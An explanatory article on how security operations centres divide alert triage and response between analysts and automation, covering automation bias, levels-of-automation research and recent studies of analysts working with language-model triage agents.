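# Dividing work between analysts and automation in security operations, and automation bias

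## What does a security operations centre do, and which of its decisions can be automated?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the core of the job as detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. It also describes other functions, such as threat intelligence and hunting for hidden intruders.

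Much of a security operations centre's work starts with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be malicious. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are often tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a small fraction point to real attacks. The first decision about an alert is triage, which either closes it as harmless or escalates it for investigation. Analysts usually work in three tiers, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Tier 1 analysts do triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders. An AI triage system is software that uses machine learning or a language model to judge alerts, whether it advises an analyst or closes alerts itself.

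### One alert, from log entry to locked account

Suppose an employee's account signs in to company email from Madrid at 09:02 and from São Paulo at 09:41, Madrid time. The flight between the two cities takes more than ten hours, so either the employee's internet traffic took an unusual route or somebody else has the password.

The email service logs each sign-in with the account, the time, the internet address and some details of the device. A detection rule compares these entries, and no person reads them as they come in. This common comparison is called "impossible travel". Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes a version that spends seven days learning a new user's habits, then flags activity in two places when the time between is shorter than the journey should take. It compares locations by country or region and ignores neighbours, so sign-ins from Madrid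 and Lisbon would not trigger an alert. Wei and colleagues use a simpler test, which looks for sign-ins more than 500 miles apart in too little time to make the trip.

Software makes many judgements before any alert exists. Microsoft leaves out addresses that do not correspond to a physical place, such as those of cloud providers and virtual private networks (VPNs, which route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere). Its software then labels each of the two sign-ins normal or suspicious. If both look normal, it suppresses the case, so no analyst sees it. Microsoft lists impossible travel among the detections it calculates offline rather than during the sign-in, so an intruder may be reading mail before the alert appears.

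Suppose the São Paulo sign-in looks suspicious and the alert reaches a Tier 1 analyst. Prophet Security's *How to Investigate Impossible Travel Alerts and Cut False Positives*, a vendor's guide, allows five to ten minutes for a clean triage. The analyst first checks who owns the São Paulo IP address, since a VPN or a mobile network would explain the jump. The analyst then looks up the user, who may travel for work or share the account with colleagues. If neither lookup helps, the analyst checks how the person signed in. If the sign-in passed a second check, such as a code on a phone, an intruder would have had to hijack the session. Some harmless causes are hard to guess. In one example from Microsoft, a phone in airplane mode stays connected to the company's email while its owner flies, and triggers the alert on arrival.

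If no innocent explanation holds, the alert goes to Tier 2, where an analyst investigates what else the account did. The analyst compares the device and browser with the ones the employee normally uses, looks for large downloads, and checks the mailbox rules, because intruders often forward a victim's mail to an outside address. Microsoft warns that such a rule may have an inconspicuous name, such as a single full stop. Someone may also call the employee's manager.

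The next step is containment. For a confirmed case, Microsoft advises suspending the user, marking the account as compromised and resetting the password. An analyst can do this by hand or approve a script that does it, or the SOC can let the script run without approval.

### What each kind of software decides

Four kinds of software can act on the Madrid alert, and they differ mainly in how much of the judgement a person made in advance.

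The oldest layer is the log-search platform, known as SIEM (security information and event management). *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, describes it as software that collects logs from across a network in one place and applies rules and filters to them. The only decision a SIEM automates is whether a pattern is present. People choose the pattern and have to keep adjusting it as the network changes.

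SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms act after detection. They run playbooks, which are scripts that specify which actions follow which event. The Directorate's examples of these actions include isolating a machine, blocking traffic and revoking credentials. If the conditions in the script are met, the platform suspends the account, whether or not the employee is really in Brazil.

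Machine-learning classifiers replace the hand-written condition with one that software derives from past data. A classifier takes a fixed set of features (the distance, the address's history, the user's habits) and returns a score or a label. People still choose the features and the score above which an alert goes to an analyst. In practice, rules and classifiers have become harder to tell apart. Microsoft's impossible-travel detection already uses machine learning to discard obviously harmless cases, and in June 2025 the company began replacing its anomaly policies with a model that adapts its detection logic without customer configuration.

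Language-model agents go further, because they also choose which evidence to collect. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one such agent. The agent first reads the alert and stops if the activity looks clearly harmless. Otherwise it checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, searches the logs, and chooses further searches based on the earlier results. It then gives a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and a written explanation. The process is close to what the Tier 1 analyst did above, and takes the agent about a minute.

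CORTEX, Wei and colleagues' system, splits the same job among several agents with separate roles, and it can return a verdict of "undetermined" when there is too little evidence. On recorded investigations from working SOCs, it had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It was slower, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert compared with the single agent's 45. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

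Software can therefore carry out every step in handling this alert, including contacting the manager, for which Microsoft suggests an automated message. Whether software should make the final decision at a given step depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The base rate is the fraction of alerts in a queue that are truly malicious. It can be very low in a SOC. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical example with 100,000 alerts and an AI triage system that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts.

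| | Truly malicious | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged malicious | 9 (true positives) | 1,000 (false positives) | 1,009 |
| Judged harmless | 1 (false negative) | 98,990 (true negatives) | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Recall is the fraction of malicious alerts that the system judges malicious, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the fraction of alerts judged malicious that really are, here 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%. An analyst who reviews the flagged alerts will see more than a hundred false alarms for each attack, even though the system judges about 99% of all alerts correctly. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here, because a system that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no attacks.

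People apply "positive" and "negative" to two different judgements. For a detection tool, every alert is a positive, and a false negative is an attack that raised no alert. In triage, the alert already exists, and "positive" means that a person or a system judged it malicious. Microsoft adds a category in between, the benign true positive, where the rule correctly detected suspicious activity that turned out to be authorised, such as a security test. "False-positive rate" also has two meanings. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that get a malicious verdict (1% in the table), while many industry reports mean the share of alerts that turn out to be false (over 99% of the flagged alerts). Wei and colleagues cite estimates of nearly 99% and of 40–45% within one paragraph, and loose definitions may explain part of that gap.

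A false alarm in triage takes five or ten minutes of an analyst's time. A missed attack may cost nothing if another alert catches the intruder an hour later, but it could also lead to a data breach, which costs $4.88 million on average according to IBM's 2024 estimate, quoted by Ndichu and colleagues. If an analyst's hour costs $60, a ten-minute check costs $10 and pays for itself if it has better than about a one in 490,000 chance of preventing an average breach. With one alert in 10,000 malicious, checking every alert is therefore worth the money, even if most missed attacks would have done no harm. But spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 alerts would take nearly 17,000 hours, or some 2,080 eight-hour shifts. Few organisations could staff that, which is the basic reason for automating triage.

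False alarms also become more harmful once a person or script acts on them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident, trigger automatic isolation and disrupt services. CORTEX deliberately errs towards escalation at the triage stage, where a false alarm only wastes time. It sends an alert to a person if any one of its checks indicates that the alert should be escalated.

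### Words for dividing the work

Function allocation is the choice of which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to people and which to machines. For the Madrid alert, a SOC might let software look up the addresses, leave the verdict to a Tier 1 analyst, and have a playbook reset the password once the analyst agrees. Decision share is the fraction of alerts or decisions that the machine settles without a person, and it depends on what is counted. If the system in the table closed everything it judged harmless and passed on the rest, its decision share would be 99%. Counting the pairs of sign-ins that the detection software suppressed before they became alerts would raise the share without any change in the SOC.

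Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Suppose an agent labels the São Paulo sign-in harmless because the address is on an out-of-date list of the company's VPN addresses. An analyst who closes the alert because of the label, without looking up the address, shows automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. A team is complacent if it reviews twenty closed alerts a month because the early samples were clean, and still reviews only twenty after a change of VPN supplier makes the agent's mistakes more frequent.

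Two kinds of error can follow. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the intruder's forwarding rule triggers no alert and nobody opens the mailbox. The Directorate warns of this danger when it says that security teams may come to rely on their platform's alerting. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice. For example, the agent labels a harmless sign-in malicious, and the analyst locks a salesperson out of email on the morning of a client meeting. The two kinds overlap when an analyst accepts a wrong "harmless, close it" verdict, because the analyst both follows bad advice and misses an attack. The harm depends on whether an attack got through, rather than on which kind of error the analyst made.

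### What the products do in late 2026

The largest vendors now offer AI triage as an ordinary product. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that Google's agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. Microsoft's agent closes the alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves the true positives open for an analyst. In May 2026 it supported three identity alerts, which did not include impossible travel. By November, Microsoft (2026) said it covered about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately it classifies them. The vendors keep people involved in containment decisions. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that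 security teams must approve high-impact actions on Microsoft's new platform. Google makes a similar promise, but TechInformed points out that its announcement gives neither false-positive rates nor detailed criteria for when containment needs a person's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* covers a vendor's poll in which 74% of security and IT leaders had deployed agents in their SOC.

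Most SOCs therefore still have to decide how to divide the work, and no percentage split is obviously right. Whether people can check the machine's part is a separate question, and the usual design makes checking hard. The agent's false alarms go to an analyst, who has at least a chance to notice them. An attack it misses becomes one of the 98,991 closed alerts in the table, which nobody reviews unless the SOC has assigned someone to do it.

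## How have researchers divided work between people and machines?

Engineers had to decide how to divide work between people and machines long before security operations centres existed. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. Fitts and his co-authors thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once.

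The list implies that designers should allocate functions by breaking a job into tasks and giving each one to people or machines, depending on which does it better. Engineers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), automation was one of Fitts's three main remedies for unreliable human performance, along with training and design.

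In triage, Fitts's list would have software count failed sign-ins and an analyst judge whether an email sounds like the finance director. But its entries go out of date. For example, it assigns pattern recognition to people, and detection software now does much of that. The list also summarized expert opinion and wasn't based on trials comparing different divisions of work. And it gives each task to either a person or a machine, whereas an agent and an analyst often work on the same alert, with the agent proposing a verdict and the analyst accepting or rejecting it.

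### From a list to a scale

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of automation for tasks shared between people and machines. The levels are paraphrased here.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
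| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because the machine stops waiting for approval and acts unless somebody vetoes the action in time. If nobody in a SOC is watching the screen overnight, level 6 works like level 7, where the machine acts first and then informs people.

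Scales of this kind also appear in official design guidance. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, includes a chart of automation levels from high to low. But the ten levels mostly concern who chooses an action and who performs it. An analyst could approve every action, which is level 5, while seeing only the evidence that software had selected, and the scale could not record that selection.

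### One phishing alert in four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed setting the level of automation separately for four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Suppose an employee in accounts reports an email that appears to come from a supplier and links to a sign-in page. Forty colleagues received the same message, and two entered their passwords. The table shows each stage at a low and a high level of automation.

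| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The analyst looks up the sender's domain, opens the link in an isolated machine and searches the mail logs for other recipients | Software does all the lookups and selects which results to show |
| Analysing it | The analyst compares the message with the supplier's real emails and decides whether it is phishing | A model weighs the evidence and returns "phishing, high confidence" |
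| Choosing an action | The analyst considers what to delete, whom to warn and which accounts to lock | Software settles on deleting all forty copies and resetting two passwords |
| Carrying it out | The analyst deletes the messages and resets the passwords by hand | A script does both at once and records the result |

A SOC can mix the two columns almost freely. One team might automate nearly all the thinking and none of the action, by having an agent gather the evidence and give a verdict before an analyst decides what to do and does it. Another might do roughly the opposite, using no agent, only a script that deletes a message from every mailbox once three employees report it.

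It is hard to say which of these teams is more automated. Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who pooled experiments on automation in 2014, would rank one system above another if it had a higher level of automation, reached a later stage, or both. If one system had the higher level and the other reached the later stage, they thought the two couldn't be ranked without a common scale for stages and levels, and they doubted that anyone could build one.

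A single product can also have two profiles. When Microsoft's triage agent judges a reported email harmless, it closes the alert itself, so all four stages are automatic, but when it judges one malicious, the automation ends after the analysis. A decision share of, say, 90% measures how often the agent finishes alone. It doesn't measure how much of the analysis the agent did on the other 10%.

### The objections

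The best-known objection, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is older than the stage model and deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

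An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skills, which deteriorate without use, and knowledge, which people recall efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this.

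Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a computer's decisions is also difficult in principle, because companies install the computer to make those decisions better or faster than a person can. The person can't follow each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

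Some of this applies less well to triage, because analysts don't need manual skill at controlling valves, and an alert can wait longer than a runaway reaction. But the loss of knowledge seems to carry over well. An analyst who has read thousands of sign-in alerts knows which strange ones are normal for the company. If an agent takes over those alerts, the analyst stops learning from them, and new recruits never gain that knowledge.

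Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also said that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors, which are wrong machine verdicts inserted on purpose to see whether people catch them, might have the same effect, although a SOC can tell its analysts afterwards which errors it planted.

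She based her paper's argument on other people's studies and on plant experience, and ran no experiment of her own to test it. In one study she cites, computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the practice of allocating functions by substitution, in which a machine takes over part of a job and the rest stays the same. The FAA standard's definition of automation partly reflects this idea, since it describes a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Dekker and Woods argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so counting who does what cannot capture its effects. They would rather ask how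 to make people and machines "get along together".

Suppose, for example, that an agent in a SOC begins to settle 90 of every 100 alerts. This changes the analyst's job rather than just cutting it to a tenth of its old size. The remaining ten alerts are probably the hard ones, and each may arrive with a written verdict that the analyst has to accept or dispute. Somebody also has to take on the new task of checking a sample of the other ninety.

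This is a good argument against treating the percentage as a description of the work. It is less helpful to a manager configuring the agent, because "get along together" does not settle whether the agent may delete an email.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of stages and levels accept much of the criticism. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves written that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. In their model, a designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then asks how it would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designer also considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Fitts's list did not include this evaluation, and the criticism about treating machines as mere substitutes for people applies much more to that list.

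Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered a later critic, David Kaber, who doubted that the concept was much use in design. Wickens, a co-author of the 2000 model, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a designer can use the stage and level of automation to predict roughly how people will perform. If so, the scheme is useful even though it leaves out most of what makes one workplace different from another; otherwise, it only provides terms for describing automation.

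### What 18 experiments found

The meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues is the main evidence on prediction. They expected more automation to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails, a trade-off they called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther.

They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau ranges from −1, if every increase in automation goes with a decrease in the outcome, to 1, if every increase goes with an increase.

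| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the strongest of these results. The fall in performance after a breakdown is also statistically significant. The workload result is borderline and varied widely across experiments. Participants reported less work with more automation in six experiments, more work in two, and no difference in four.

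To see where the harm appears, Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six of the experiments, which compared automation that only supports the analysis of information with automation that also helps to choose an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Their explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation, and so can recover when the automation stops.

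The −0.90 appears to be the average of just two experiments, the only ones of the six that measured performance after a breakdown. It is still a good reason to suspect a boundary between analysis and action, but weak evidence of how steeply performance drops there. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without drawbacks, so a medium level is not automatically safe. They advised keeping people who may have to take over at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

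For the phishing alert, the boundary lies between the verdict "phishing, high confidence" and the action "delete all forty copies". Closing an alert as harmless is also an action, so an agent that does so has crossed the boundary, even if its settings forbid it to delete an email or lock an account.

These experiments measured recovery after a complete breakdown, so they are an imperfect comparison for a SOC, where an AI triage system that gives a wrong verdict keeps running and may add a fluent explanation. Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors among their signs of poor situation awareness. The evidence on awareness is more mixed, since it fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and improved in two. The meta-analysis therefore provides stronger evidence about people resuming work by hand than about people noticing that a running system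 is wrong, which is the more common problem in triage.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such results apply to complex workplaces at all. In their view, complex systems are different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. They prefer to base design principles on evidence from complex workplaces rather than deduce performance from a general model. Onnasch and colleagues did not find that the trade-off depended on participants' expertise, but three experiments with experts could hardly settle the question.

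Studies of partly automated cars, which the driver has to supervise, have disagreed in similar ways. Some found that the automation left drivers with a less suitable mental workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis because of these conflicting findings, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

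### Five levels for security operations

Security researchers have adapted these ideas to the SOC. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, modelled on the standard levels for self-driving cars. Each level covers a range on a scale from 0 (manual) to 1 (fully autonomous).

| Level | Autonomy | Example in a SOC |
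|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | about 0 | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1, assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Software scores alerts by severity, and analysts decide |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Software prepares the isolation of a critical server and waits for approval |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Software removes phishing emails and blocks addresses, and calls an analyst when uncertain |
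| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Software handles incidents from start to finish, and analysts audit it |

Mohsin and colleagues calculate the right level of autonomy for a task from how complex it is (C), how risky it is (R) and how far the analysts trust the AI (T), each between 0 and 1. Their formula is A = 1 − (aC + bR)(1 − T), where a and b are weights between 0 and 1. With invented values of 0.4 for complexity, 0.6 for risk and 0.5 for trust, and both weights at 0.5, the phishing alert has an autonomy of 0.75, which is Level 3. If trust rises to 0.8, autonomy rises to 0.9 and the alert moves to Level 4.

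With complete trust, the formula always sets autonomy to 1, however dangerous the task. With no trust and everything else at its maximum, it gives −1, which is off the scale. Mohsin and colleagues don't say how to choose the weights. Trust is itself a weighted sum of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed so far and how little uncertainty it has, so an agent could apparently gain autonomy by writing better explanations, even if its verdicts didn't improve.

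The framework rates the trust each task requires as high, medium or low, without giving numbers. Blocking a known malicious address requires high trust, and classifying phishing emails with human review requires medium trust. Investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw requires only low trust, because people keep most of the control. A SOC could use these ratings as a rough guide to which tasks to delegate first, but not to determine when an agent is reliable enough to move from medium to high trust.

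Mohsin and colleagues also define human involvement as 1 minus autonomy, so involvement falls whenever autonomy rises. This returns to a single scale, much like Sheridan and Verplank's, and loses the distinction between the four stages. An analyst whose agent gathers all the evidence may be more involved in the decision than one who spends the morning looking up addresses.

In the framework's case study, Mohsin and colleagues tested an assistant called CyberAlly, built on one of OpenAI's language models, in war games at a simulated port, with human teams of four attackers and ten defenders. The attackers targeted depth sensors, a conveyor belt for iron ore and a driverless train. CyberAlly worked mainly at Level 2, where it needed approval for major actions. The false-positive rate fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours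 to 90 minutes.

These are big improvements, but the study describes no comparison group that defended the port without CyberAlly, so it is hard to tell how much came from the assistant rather than from practice. The team had also trained CyberAlly on data from five exercises in the same series, which may have made the attacks familiar to it. The analysts at first checked everything CyberAlly produced, then checked less as it proved accurate. Mohsin and colleagues interpret this as earned trust. It could equally be the beginning of complacency, and they did not test for that by giving the analysts wrong verdicts.

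### Automate, augment or collaborate

*A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is about when the machine should hand over a case. It describes three modes. In automated mode, the AI decides alone. In augmented mode, it passes the case to a person with context and suggestions. In collaborative mode, which is for cases the person can't decide either, the two investigate together, with the analyst asking for further analyses and the AI proposing next steps.

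A component called the rejector selects between the automated and augmented modes. It learns what familiar cases look like and scores how well each new case matches them. If the score is above a threshold, a classifier decides the case; otherwise, it goes to a person. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that fits the augmented mode. It learns from analysts' earlier investigations which context is most relevant to an alert, and leaves the analyst to validate the alert.

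With the rejector, the decision share depends on how familiar the alerts are instead of being set as a target. In a week of familiar alerts, most would go to the machine, while a new kind of attack would send more cases to people. But the rule doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The machine would probably also handle an attacker's activity if it resembled a familiar kind of case.

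Tariq and colleagues tested the design on three sets of small images and on KDDCup99, a public collection of network-traffic records. Their classifier achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of over 99% on the types of attack it had trained on. It scored 33.4% on the full test, which included types it had never seen. This shows why a system needs a way to decline a case.

The benefit of handing records to people is much less clear, because the people were simulated. When a simulated expert took the unfamiliar records, the score rose only to 35.2%, because the expert could recognise fewer than 5% of them. Adding the collaborative mode raised the score to as much as 96.2%. But Tariq and colleagues set the success rate of collaboration in advance, at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and the highest score assumes 100%.

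In a further test, GPT-4 simulated three analysts with different levels of experience, and each discussed cases with an AI collaborator that was also GPT-4. The best pairing scored 85.7%, equivalent to six out of seven types of attack. Simulated analysts can show that the procedure runs from start to finish, but not whether a tired human analyst would question the collaborator's answer.

Sources describe the group's other work differently. Mohsin and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Baruwal Chhetri's team with a prototype that reduced missed attacks. CSIRO's project page, *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, calls the same work a "vision paper", which suggests a proposal more than a trial. The page also mentions a 2025 journal version of A2C with "real-world cybersecurity studies", but its summary doesn't indicate whether working analysts took part. The 2024 A2C experiments tested the software's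 ability to recognise unfamiliar cases, but assumed the human part of the design rather than testing it.

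## How do security teams divide the work today?

Most security teams now use AI somewhere, but it is hard to tell how much of the work it does. Several recent surveys come from companies that sell AI for SOCs, so they are only a rough guide to adoption. BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* covers a Gurucul survey, ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* covers a Dropzone AI survey, and CIO Dive covers one that the Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl. Boughton and Reid ran an academic survey for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), but it was small and they recruited mainly through LinkedIn.

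| Survey | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gurucul, over 700 security leaders | Deploying, piloting or evaluating AI tools | 87% |
| Gurucul, same respondents | Using them across core detection and response | 31% |
| Crogl, 649 IT and security practitioners | Having adopted some form of AI | 62% |
| Dropzone AI | Using AI in full production | 39% |
| Boughton and Reid, 58 security professionals | Using at least one AI-driven technology | 68% |

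The definitions probably explain much of the spread, since Gurucul's figure falls from 87% for trying AI to 31% for relying on it. None of these numbers measures the share of decisions that automation makes, because a team that uses a chatbot to tidy its reports counts as an adopter just as much as a team whose agent closes most alerts without an analyst reading them. Studies that recorded analysts' work are better evidence of who does what.

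### What analysts asked a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems around the clock. They had volunteered for a pilot and could ask the model about any work task.

The largest group of queries, 31%, was about commands. An analyst would paste in a line that had run on somebody's computer and ask what it did. In another 22%, analysts asked the model to write or improve text, often with a request as short as "make this better", and 11% were about code, scripts and search patterns. Analysts also asked about malware and email rules, and a few of the longer conversations seem to have been about their CVs.

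About 41% of exchanges were single questions, and three quarters of the longer conversations had only two or three. Use varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while Singh and colleagues classed 34 as light users. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. The two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

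CSIRO researchers (2025) found that only 4% of the analysts' requests were for a direct answer, such as "is this malicious?" CSIRO attributes this to analysts preferring evidence and context so that they could decide for themselves.

That may be right, but the set-up would have produced a low figure anyway. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. For an alert like the Madrid sign-in, it could not have looked up the employee's travel plans or usual device. Even analysts who would have accepted a verdict from a better-informed system had little reason to ask GPT-4 for one.

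The 4% may also understate the model's influence on verdicts. When analysts asked about a command, the answer often included an inferred purpose and pointed out anything suspicious. In one example, an analyst asked only for an explanation, but GPT-4's answer contained most of a verdict: the command was trying to log in as a user without a password. Singh and colleagues studied the questions but did not systematically code the answers, so their data don't show how often analysts adopted the model's view. Ndichu and colleagues similarly caution that usage figures do not directly measure the quality or accuracy of investigations.

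### Building a companion inside a SOC

Later projects connected language models more closely to analysts' work. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students spent six months with the security team of a multinational company. They built a language-model companion with three tools. One wrote search queries for the team's log platform, another looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security software and drafted emails to their owners, and the third turned incident data into a root-cause report.

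At first, the query tool could not take in the details of an alert, so it filled its queries with generic or invented values. Nearly all its examples came from the vendor's website. The students added a box for log data, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute queries from their own investigations. Analysts then used the tool more often and reported that it disrupted their work much less.

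The tool for finding silent computers was of little help unless it could query internal systems by itself. The company's AI governance team had not approved that, so analysts kept using the tool by hand. The division of work in this case depended mostly on the missing approval, rather than on what the analysts wanted or what the model could do.

According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the companion's output as provisional. They considered whether they could quickly make sense of a result, whether similar inputs gave similar answers, and whether the tool saved more effort than checking it took. The researchers learned this by watching and talking to people who were helping to build the tools, and did not measure how many mistakes the analysts caught.

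One newly recruited analyst reported starting investigations with the root-cause tool "to get an approach", which means reading the tool's explanation before forming their own. When the students collected ideas for new features, the analysts' suggestions included a tool that would give the probability that an alert was false, so at least some analysts would apparently like a verdict or something close to one.

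### What analysts kept and what they changed

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of work in more detail at the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as Tier 1 analysts while they developed an agent called the Companion. It reads an alert, checks outside addresses against threat intelligence, searches the logs, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It has read-only access to the SOC's systems, and an analyst has to file the final report.

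Six experienced analysts chose to use the Companion on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of those alerts. Banstola and colleagues compared each of its drafts with the report the analyst filed. Analysts reused at least part of the text in 91% of cases, but kept the verdict in only 67% and the recommendation in 69%. They tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to write their own report. The most common partial edit was to keep the analysis and delete the recommended action.

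The published counts are enough to work out where the verdicts changed.

| Companion's draft verdict | Filed as harmless | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 alerts) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 alerts) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 alerts) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 36 changes, 34 made the verdict less serious. Analysts often had a good reason. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that they filed as harmless were caused by Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that can look suspicious on a company network but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the Companion had no tool for finding it out. Of the seven "malicious" drafts that ended as harmless, six were judgement calls, and in the other the Companion had clearly made a mistake, treating a malware sample that the alert cited as background reading as though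 it were on the computer.

The first row is more worrying because analysts accepted all 38 "harmless" drafts, and any attack the Companion had missed would be among them. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts could see the evidence. But nobody reinvestigated the alerts independently, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who had read the drafts were not independent judges of their accuracy. We therefore can't tell from this row whether the analysts checked every draft carefully or checked none.

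Analysts also deleted the Companion's expressions of uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them. In many cases they probably knew enough to resolve the doubt. But anyone who later audits only the closed reports will see firmer conclusions than the software produced, and won't know which ones the analysts changed.

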